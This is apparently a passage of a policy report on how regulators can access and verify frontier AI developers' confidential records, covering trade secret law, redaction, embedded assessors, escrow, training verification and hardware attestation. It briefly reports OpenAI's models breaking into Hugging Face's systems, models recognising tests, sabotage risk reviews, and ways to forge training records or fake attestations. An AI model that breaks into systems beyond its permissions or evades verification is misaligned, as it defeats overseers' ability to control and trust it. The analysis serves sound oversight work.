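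Safety test results have the weakest claim to trade secret protection. A bad result may embarrass a developer and alarm its customers, but that does not make it valuable to a rival. Anyone with access to a released model can also reproduce its score on a public test. A developer has a better case for protecting private test questions, the thresholds at which its filters act, and the scores of unreleased models, which reveal how fast the developer is progressing.

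This order suits officials who want to check safety claims, since the test results they need are the hardest to protect as trade secrets. It is less helpful to an agency that wants to maintain a model, because weights and recipes have the strongest protection. Even so, trade secrets are open to disclosure unless a rule exempts them, as GSA's June draft for purchase contracts would have done.

### What protects a secret that officials hold

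The Trade Secrets Act, a US criminal law, forbids federal officials to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information that they learn through their jobs, unless another law authorises the disclosure. An official who breaks the Act loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. A company cannot sue under the Act, but since *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its records unlawfully.

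The Act mainly covers government employees, so an agency that consults outside experts needs a confidentiality agreement with them. The Act also does not prevent Congress from demanding records directly from a company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about the pace of its research. Prosecutors could not charge a member of Congress who read a secret aloud at a hearing, because the Constitution protects what members say there.

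Journalists and rivals can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from someone else. The Supreme Court widened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamps. Since the 1970s, lower courts had generally required agencies to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court did not decide whether the promise is essential.

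This exemption covers more than trade secrets. A developer's unflattering test results might not qualify as trade secrets, because no rival could profit from them, yet still count as commercial information that the company keeps private. An agency that expects to publish such results should say so before it accepts them, because a general promise of secrecy could prevent it from publishing them later. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, and courts have disagreed about what that means for business information. Results from the government's own tests are easier to release because the government did not obtain them from the company, although they may contain company secrets.

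Article 78 of the AI Act is the European counterpart. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code, with exceptions for cases such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Article 78 sets no criminal penalty, so the consequences of leaking a document depend on staff rules and other laws. EU law on public access to documents also protects commercial interests, unless the public interest in disclosure outweighs them. The American exemption for business information has no such balancing test.

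The duty to delete makes theft less damaging, but it prevents the AI Office from keeping a permanent archive. If a model released in 2027 causes an accident in 2032, the office may have to ask the developer for the same records again.

### When disclosure might take property

Some developers argue that a disclosure law can violate the US Constitution even if its purpose is legitimate. Their argument has six premises:

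1. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation.
2. A trade secret is property.
3. Its value depends on the owner's power to keep rivals from using it, and publication permanently ends that power.
4. A law that forces publication therefore takes the property, even though the owner still has the document.
5. The owner reasonably expected to keep the information secret when it spent money on it.
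6. The law provides no compensation.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on their effects on health and the environment. The agency could publish some of the data and use them to judge rivals' applications. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

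| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with health and safety data open to the public | No |

Monsanto lost on the latest data because it had knowingly accepted the terms in return for permission to sell pesticides. Even for data from the middle period, it could only claim money afterward and could not ask a court to block the law.

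*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) limits how far a state can rely on that bargain. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and its health department could publish the lists if it found that doing so could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court ruled that the law was an unconstitutional taking, though the judges in the majority gave different reasons. According to the lead opinion, permission to sell a lawful product was not a benefit that the state could exchange for the companies' secrets, and it was doubtful that publishing every ingredient would do much for public health.

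The Supreme Court took a similar view of ordinary sales in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), distinguishing *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. A state would therefore want to show that a frontier model is more like a pesticide than an ordinary product such as the raisins in *Horne*, and that the documents it requires concern the danger. The distinction is not clean, because cigarettes are hazardous too. A law that required safety results for future models would still fit *Monsanto* fairly well, but one that forced developers to publish the exact data mix of models they had already released would be much easier to challenge.

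Most of the argument does not apply to confidential disclosure. If only officials read a training recipe, rivals still cannot use it, and the secret keeps most of its value to the developer. A regulator would still have to be careful about using the recipe for other purposes, because the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that using one company's data to approve a rival's product could also be a taking.

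### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013, a modest disclosure law, is a test case for the trade secret argument. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train generative AI systems available to the public in California, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) lists the subjects the summary must cover, including the sources and types of data, whether the data contain personal information, and any use of synthetic data.

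Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the state's training data law in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI alleged that the law was a taking, that it compelled the company to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and that it was too vague to follow.

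On 4 March 2026 a federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the judge accepted xAI's standing to sue, partly because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but found the takings claim too abstract. xAI had not shown that the summary would reveal any particular trade secret. Its case was also weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, as Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* points out.

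The judge decided only that xAI had not justified a preliminary injunction, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the ruling by calling it the first federal one to uphold a state AI transparency law. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Outside groups had until 22 July to file briefs supporting the law, and CAIDP expected a decision later in 2026. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from the free-speech institute at Columbia University, argues that the public needs to know more about systems that shape what people read online.

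The law also covers systems that developers released before it existed, which may help xAI. Unlike Monsanto after 1978, those developers did not accept publication as a condition of sale. But they had no official promise of secrecy either, so *Monsanto* does not settle the question. Lawfare expects later laws to demand enough detail to threaten real secrets, even if AB 2013 does not. Courts would then have to decide whether forced publication was a taking, which this judge did not do.

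### The risk of theft from a government archive

Another objection is security. A government might want copies of the weights and recipes of every leading model so that it can keep the models working or investigate accidents, but a single break-in could then expose all of them. Hackers have stolen sensitive government files before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-check records on 21.5 million people.

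An archive holding several developers' weights mainly adds the risk that thieves get all of them at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five developers has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, an archive with copies of all five has a 2% chance, and the thefts are independent. The archive raises each developer's risk from 5% to 6.9%, but it raises the chance that thieves get all five models in the same year from about one in three million to about 2%. The risk would rise further if several governments each kept an archive.

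Governments already protect nuclear designs and could protect model weights in a similar way, though this is more reasonable to expect of a defence laboratory than of a small office with a tight budget. Attackers also target private assessors. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

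Most oversight does not require governments to keep an archive of model weights. The EU's documentation form contains a few thousand words about a model, which would help a thief much less than the model itself. Officials can also inspect the most sensitive files at the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that assessors who work inside a developer can see more under stronger security controls. The risk of theft is therefore a strong argument against a permanent central store of weights and detailed training recipes, but a weak argument against letting officials read them.

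### Redaction with reasons

The simplest way to disclose a document without publishing its secrets is to remove passages and explain why. The developer keeps the full version, a regulator or chosen reviewer may read it, and everyone else gets the redacted version. The removed passages stay unpublished unless the parties have agreed on a date or event for their release.

A redacted report can still give readers enough information. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted versions of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work, and answered requests for further evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In its report on four companies in early 2026, METR said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

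METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving shows how redaction can fail. METR had access to internal benchmark scores, computing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, and submitted a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

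METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It estimated a twofold speed-up but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The public version includes one supporting measurement, a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's rough estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot fully check that estimate or judge whether some shortage will soon slow progress.

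In its statement on the redactions, METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, reproduces the statement in German. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

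Anthropic's worry about helping other developers go faster is a fair reason not to publish the details, but it does not justify withholding them from a regulator with a secure room. A redacted report may also give the wrong overall impression. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

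The main weakness of redaction is that the developer decides what to remove. An independent official who could read both the full and redacted versions and overrule a redaction would help. An expiry date for redactions would also help, since many training secrets lose their value within a year or two.

### Reading on the developer's premises

A developer can also keep every document on its own computers and let officials come to read them, so that only the officials' notes and conclusions leave the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If some material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarise it for the auditors. Officials need the developer's permission to enter unless a law gives them the right to do so.

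Outside reviewers are often limited by time. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first, and six in total after being invited back twice. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than people. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

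On-site reading works well for a specific question, such as whether a training log shows that the developer penalised suspicious reasoning. It works poorly for investigating a problem that nobody has yet defined, because readers may not know which of a million transcripts matter. It also leaves an agency with no documents to use in maintaining a model. If the developer closes, the agency loses access to the documents as well as its supplier.

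### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors stay for weeks or months, use company equipment and may talk to staff. The developer still holds the documents. The assessors hold what they learn, and the main trigger for release is the report they publish at the end. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders access like an employee's. The agreements that followed differ considerably:

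| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A few models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
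| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold items for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on any further access |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

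CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the new Anthropic terms, under which Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. The terms do not apply to METR's heavily redacted assessment, which began earlier and which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described as separate work. If Anthropic follows the terms, METR's next report should contain more of its evidence.

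Anthropic's other assessors have fewer rights. The company is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, assessors investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has this level of access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, assessors receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

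Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. The company wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, but withholding the architecture limits what they can know. The evaluator METR can study how a model behaves and how staff use it without knowing its architecture, but it may struggle to check a claim about the model's size.

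OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish what they find about it. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the limits affected its conclusions.

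Conversations with employees are especially restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research may have substantive discussions only with staff on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI first. A worried engineer would probably not speak freely under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, added that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

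Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI delay the publication of an awkward fact by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined. OpenAI may request redactions, but not of findings that are merely unfavourable.

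Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, concludes that an assessment on these terms is not truly independent. That is a fair description of the access, since OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides what they see. But Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report apart from the publication limits, so its findings may still have value. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as voluntary work with credible partners, but says it falls short of the promised employee-like access.

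Assessors who work for several developers could reveal one company's secrets to a rival. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic is kept separate from its other staff. That should reassure OpenAI, which also has an agreement with METR, but the separation may make METR less able to notice when two companies share a weakness.

None of these agreements guarantees officials the unredacted findings, which is the largest gap for a government. The proposed FRONTIER Act has its own access rules, but for now each developer negotiates separately. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

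### Escrow

Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds the developer's material and gives it to the government only after an agreed event, such as the developer closing or ending support for the model. American bankruptcy law can invalidate a contract term that takes effect merely because a company files for bankruptcy, so it is safer to tie release to the developer's failure to provide the service. The contract also needs to state what the government may do with the material.

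The escrow agent is another target for thieves. To reduce the risk, the developer can encrypt the deposit and split the key among, say, five organisations so that any three can open it together. A thief who obtained two parts would learn nothing about the key. But if three organisations lost their parts, nobody could open the deposit.

Deposited weights and code are of little immediate use to an agency that lacks the staff and hardware to run them. One copy of a model as large as Qwen3.8 needs several servers, and a busy agency would need several copies. Engineers might first have to adapt the code to different chips. If an agency started looking for chips and engineers only when its supplier closed, it could be without the model for months.

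An agency can shorten that delay by arranging the computers in advance, perhaps through a standing contract with a cloud company, and by keeping a few engineers who have already restored the model from the deposit. They should restore it again after each major update, because last year's deposit may not contain the model now in use. For many office tasks, though, a tested second model from another supplier would be cheaper than this preparation. Escrow makes more sense for a model that an agency cannot easily replace, such as one inside a ship's navigation system.

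Escrow is more practical for records that officials only need to read. A developer could deposit its training logs, internal test results and records of release decisions every few months, and investigators could open them after a serious accident. The investigators would need people who understand the records, but they would not need a large cluster of chips. The developer could not secretly change the deposited copy after the accident, although it could have left something out of the deposit.

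## How officials can check that the documents are true and complete

Fines for false answers deter developers only if officials can recognise false answers. Most errors in a large set of documents are probably unintentional, but they can mislead an evaluator as badly as lies. Accurate documents are also of little use if they describe the wrong version of the product, or if the document officials needed is missing.

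### More documents than anyone can read

GAO found that all five defence programmes it examined struggled to review the documents they received. The F/A-18 team rejected 80% of deliveries for improper labels. Two people checked 5% of the documents in each delivery, and the team sent the whole delivery back if they found any error. This saved time because the contractor had to look for the remaining mistakes, but officials still found the work labour-intensive.

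Stryker officials were unsure whether their programme had reviewed everything it received. Staff on the Virginia-class submarine did not check all the labels. An F-35 official told GAO that the data under review were often out of date, because the contractor delivers a fixed copy from systems it keeps updating.

Officials cannot infer from the rejection rate for the F/A-18's documents how accurate the contents were, because any reviewer can spot a wrong label but only an engineer would notice that a drawing gives the wrong diameter. Maintainers may discover that a document is missing only when they need it, and officials told GAO that a correction can take months or years.

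The chance that a sample catches a problem depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a delivery has N documents, of which D are defective, and a reviewer picks n of them at random without picking any twice. The chance of finding at least one defect is:

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only good documents. For a delivery of 1,000 documents, the formula gives:

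| Defective documents | Sample of 50 | Sample of 140 | Sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 53% | 97% |
| 20 | 65% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A 5% sample is good at finding common faults. If every F/A-18 delivery had contained 1,000 documents, about 31 wrong labels in each would have produced the 80% rejection rate. But a developer that wants to hide one bad safety test may need to falsify only one document, and a reviewer who reads 50 out of 1,000 will miss it 95% of the time. Officials should read every document that a decision depends on and sample the rest.

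Officials who sample the delivered documents will not see any that the developer left out. To notice the gap, they need a list that does not come from the delivery, such as the contract's list of required data. Other records can also help. If the minutes of a release meeting mention a test report that officials have not received, or the training logs skip from run 41 to run 43, officials can ask for the report or the log of run 42.

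Software could check far more documents than a person can. GAO describes an Air Force tool that searches old contracts to find out which data the government has rights to. The Global Hawk drone programme estimated that the tool saved $1.75 million in labour. By February 2025 only the tool's own team could use it, because no single programme wanted to pay for something that served them all. Two other programmes tried Odin-DR, which uses AI to compare deliveries with the contract, and neither kept it. Today's language models could make such tools much better at finding contradictions and missing items, but the tools would still have difficulty detecting a false record that was consistent with everything else in the delivery.

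### Matching the source code to the product in use

Britain spent a decade trying to confirm that its telephone networks ran the same code its inspectors had read. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. An oversight board, set up in 2014 and chaired by the government's head of cyber security, reported on the centre's work each year.

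Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the form that the equipment runs. The centre wanted to build each product from the source code it had reviewed and compare the result with the binary that Huawei supplied. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this goal "binary equivalence". The two files could differ, as long as the inspectors could explain every difference.

Inspectors first tried to rebuild a Huawei product from its source code in 2011. They failed because, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British companies had bought. In December 2016, Huawei agreed to provide all the code.

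The HCSEC Oversight Board's early reports were fairly positive. In 2016 it called binary equivalence "very challenging" but thought the first work on it showed promise. The summary of its next report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), concluded that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. But that report also raised the problems of incomplete code and inconsistent builds, as the board recalled in 2018, so a minister who read only the conclusion could have missed how much remained unproven.

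By 2018 Huawei had redelivered all the code, and every new package contained more than the old one. That fixed the incomplete code, but Huawei still could not reliably build the same binary twice. The centre and Huawei worked on four products and made the build repeatable for one of them. The HCSEC Oversight Board said it could offer "only limited assurance" until the rest were repeatable too, which it expected by mid-2020.

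In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board explained why the builds varied. Huawei's build computers often contained leftover code from earlier jobs. Some of the tools were long out of date, and some could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. A mismatch between two binaries could therefore mean tampering or only a poorly maintained build computer, and the inspectors had no practical way to tell which. The board concluded that there was "no end-to-end integrity" in the products. No British network had been able to install the one repeatable version, because it depended on other software versions that the networks could not accommodate.

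The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had eventually verified eight product builds, though Huawei was still treating the work as a special project for Britain rather than a routine part of its engineering. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) again gave a figure of eight builds and recorded Huawei's promise to cover every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. It is hard to tell how well Huawei kept that promise because, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, the government had published no reports since 2021.

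Matching eight builds took about nine years, a full-time staff of around 40 and a supplier that mostly cooperated. A government should require repeatable builds before it inspects a developer's source code.

The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that matching source code to a binary gives no assurance about quality or security. In one mobile base station, the inspectors found code with ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating from 2006. Some lines gave an unsafe memory-copying function the name of a safe one, so a reviewer searching for the unsafe name would have missed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

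British officials made their most efficient check at a meeting with Huawei in Shanghai in June 2018. Huawei described how it controlled the outside components in its products and presented some evidence. The officials then chose one component themselves, a widely used encryption library, and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. They found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including unsupported ones with known weaknesses. An AI regulator could similarly pick a past model release and ask to see its approval record on the company's own system, before anyone has time to prepare a file.

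### What regulators were not told about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, received extensive documents about Boeing's 737 MAX, but the information about one piece of flight-control software was scattered and out of date. After two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review how it had approved the flight controls. The group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

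The software, called MCAS, moved the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the aircraft's tail, to counter a tendency for the nose to rise. Boeing designed it for certain high-speed turns and later adapted it for low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. JATR found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to reflect these changes and had not consistently updated the safety assessments. None of the documents submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

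The reviewers wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but different groups within the certification process had received different pieces of information. The reviewers believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

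An early draft of the flight crew manual described MCAS, but the description was removed during certification. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the system and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. An official who compared the drafts would have seen the deletion, so regulators should ask for earlier versions of important documents as well as the final one.

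Other gaps came from the questions the FAA asked. For a new version of an existing aircraft, its rules focused on what had changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the airflow had not changed, and MCAS did not affect it, so the review did not cover it. But MCAS relied on the sensor, and both crashes appear to have involved an interaction between the two. An AI developer that reported only the differences between two models could leave a similar gap. For example, if the old model only writes text and the new one can also run programs, the same filter might work well with the first but fail with the second.

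A document can also be complete and follow official guidance but contain a bad assumption. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds, during which MCAS would move the stabiliser by just over one degree. JATR found no studies to support the guidance behind that assumption, and cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer. A reviewer who checked only whether Boeing had followed the guidance would have missed this problem.

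The review does not establish that Boeing set out to deceive the FAA. It also criticizes the FAA, which had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. Some of these employees reportedly faced undue pressure, and the FAA office that supervised them may have had too few specialists. Whether or not an omission is deliberate, a regulator needs one current description of each important function, a record of every change, and someone on its own staff who has read the whole description.

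### Hashes of weights and data

Officials need to match a developer's records to its AI model, and cryptography solves part of this problem. The EU's documentation form asks for a hash, which is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If a developer gives a regulator the hash of a model's weights on the day of a safety test, officials can later tell whether the model in use is the same file.

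Officials can also use hashes to check training data. A developer can hash every document, combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, and continue until a single hash remains. An inspector who holds only that last hash can confirm that a document belongs to a set of a billion by checking about 30 other hashes, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. The developer does not have to reveal the rest of the data.

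A hash proves only that a record has not changed since the developer hashed it. A developer could hash a clean set of documents and train the model on a different one. To rule that out, officials need evidence that the model's weights came from training on the hashed documents.

### Rerunning part of a training run

The direct equivalent of the Banbury test would be to train the model again and compare the weights, which would cost about as much as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a cheaper method. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data the model was trained on between saves. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one saved version to the next, and checks that the results agree. Other researchers soon showed how to forge such records for less than the cost of training the model.

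In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud focused on checking whether a developer had used the data it declared. Their tests rely on a model's temporary improvement on text it has just seen. If a saved version of the model shows no such improvement on the documents listed immediately before it in the training record, the record may be false. They tested the idea on language models far smaller than today's leading ones.

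The sampling formula also applies to rerunning intervals. Suppose a run used 10,000 chips for 90 days, and the saved versions divide it into 1,000 equal intervals. Repeating 50 of them would take 5% of the original computing, or 500 similar chips for 90 days. If 20 of the 1,000 intervals were false, the sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one were false, the chance would be 5%. The official has to choose the intervals at random after the developer has committed to the hashes. Otherwise, the developer could make only the chosen intervals genuine.

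Saved versions of a model also take a lot of storage. To restart training from one, a verifier usually needs both the weights and the running averages that guide each adjustment to them. In a common set-up, these take about 12 bytes per weight in total. For a model as large as Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights, each saved version would take about 29 terabytes, and 1,000 versions would take about 29,000 terabytes.

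Even if a developer has described its training truthfully, rerunning it may give slightly different numbers, because computers round as they add and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it first adds 0.4 to 0.4 and then adds the 0.8 to 1,000, it gets 1,001. Chips add millions of numbers in an order that can vary with the hardware and the workload, and training can magnify the resulting differences. A verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, but the more it tolerates, the easier it is to pass off false records.

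Engineers can remove the disagreement between chips, but this takes extra work during training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the developer calculate with extra precision and record how it rounded certain results, so that a verifier could reproduce the training exactly on a different type of chip. The largest language model they tested had 117 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

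*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a similar problem in finished models. The company asked one model the same question 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. After it fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the company's improved software. A slowdown of about 60% might be acceptable for a few checks, but a developer would probably resist it for a whole training run.

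Verifiers can also learn to recognise normal rounding differences. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's output with what a trusted copy would have produced under the same settings. With about 300 fragments of text, they could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to four bits per weight. This would help officials detect when a hosted service has substituted another model, if someone they trust can run the declared one.

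### Attestation by secure hardware

Hardware attestation lets officials check which model is running on a server they can't access, without receiving a copy of the model. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each of the server's chips. When the server starts, secure hardware hashes the software the server loads, and that software can then hash the model's weights. The hardware signs the result with the key. Officials can check the signature against the manufacturer's records and compare the hash with the one from the safety test.

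Cloud companies mainly use this technology to assure customers that nobody is reading their data. Oversight is harder because the developer may own or control the machines and can access them unsupervised. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to connect to a server's memory and extract the keys that sign attestations. With stolen keys, an attacker can make a machine appear secure when it is not, including one with Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access, which a developer running its own data centre would have. Chipmakers generally do not promise to protect against physical attacks.

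Attestation would give officials more confidence if they combined it with sealed equipment and surprise inspections, as Brundage and colleagues propose for their highest level of audit. It covers only the machines that officials know about. A developer could run the approved model on attested chips and an undeclared model in another building, so officials would have to compare the developer's declared work with the chips it has bought and the electricity it uses.

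### What a true record of training leaves open

Even if officials confirmed that the documents are complete, that the data produced the weights, and that the weights match the model in use, they still would not know how the model will behave. The inspectors in Banbury could read the code they had matched and find its weaknesses, but nobody can read trillions of weights and predict how a model will respond to a request for help with a cyberattack.

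Officials also cannot tell from a record of the training method whether the training worked. Choi, Kang and Ahn found with their small detectors that the same procedure can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Even if a developer documented every run perfectly, an official would still have to test each detector to learn which ones worked. A verified dataset can contain a harmful example that neither the developer nor the inspector noticed among a billion documents.

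Officials can only get evidence about a model's behaviour by testing and monitoring the model itself, and this evidence is limited because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Verified records make the evidence more useful by letting officials confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. The records can also show testers which data and training methods are most likely to have caused problems.

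## Proposals for mandatory disclosure

In the United States, officials' access to an AI developer's records still depends largely on the developer's consent. Several proposals would change this. Most would require developers to write reports. Some would also give outside auditors or government examiners access to developers' files, and one would let the government demand a model's code, training data and weights.

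### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would put a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department in charge of AI security. Larger developers would have more duties, and each group in the table would also have the duties of the groups above it.

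| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an outside audit every year; send officials a summary of the risks from internal use every three months |
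| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The report on each model would cover its intended uses, the restrictions on it, the developer's risk assessments and their results, and the role of outsiders in those assessments. It would not have to describe the architecture, training data or compute. A developer could remove trade secrets from the published version, but would have to explain each redaction, keep the removed material for five years and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. The bill is inconsistent about whether officials would see the full annual audit reports. One passage gives them only a redacted report, while another requires developers to send them an unredacted copy of anything published with redactions.

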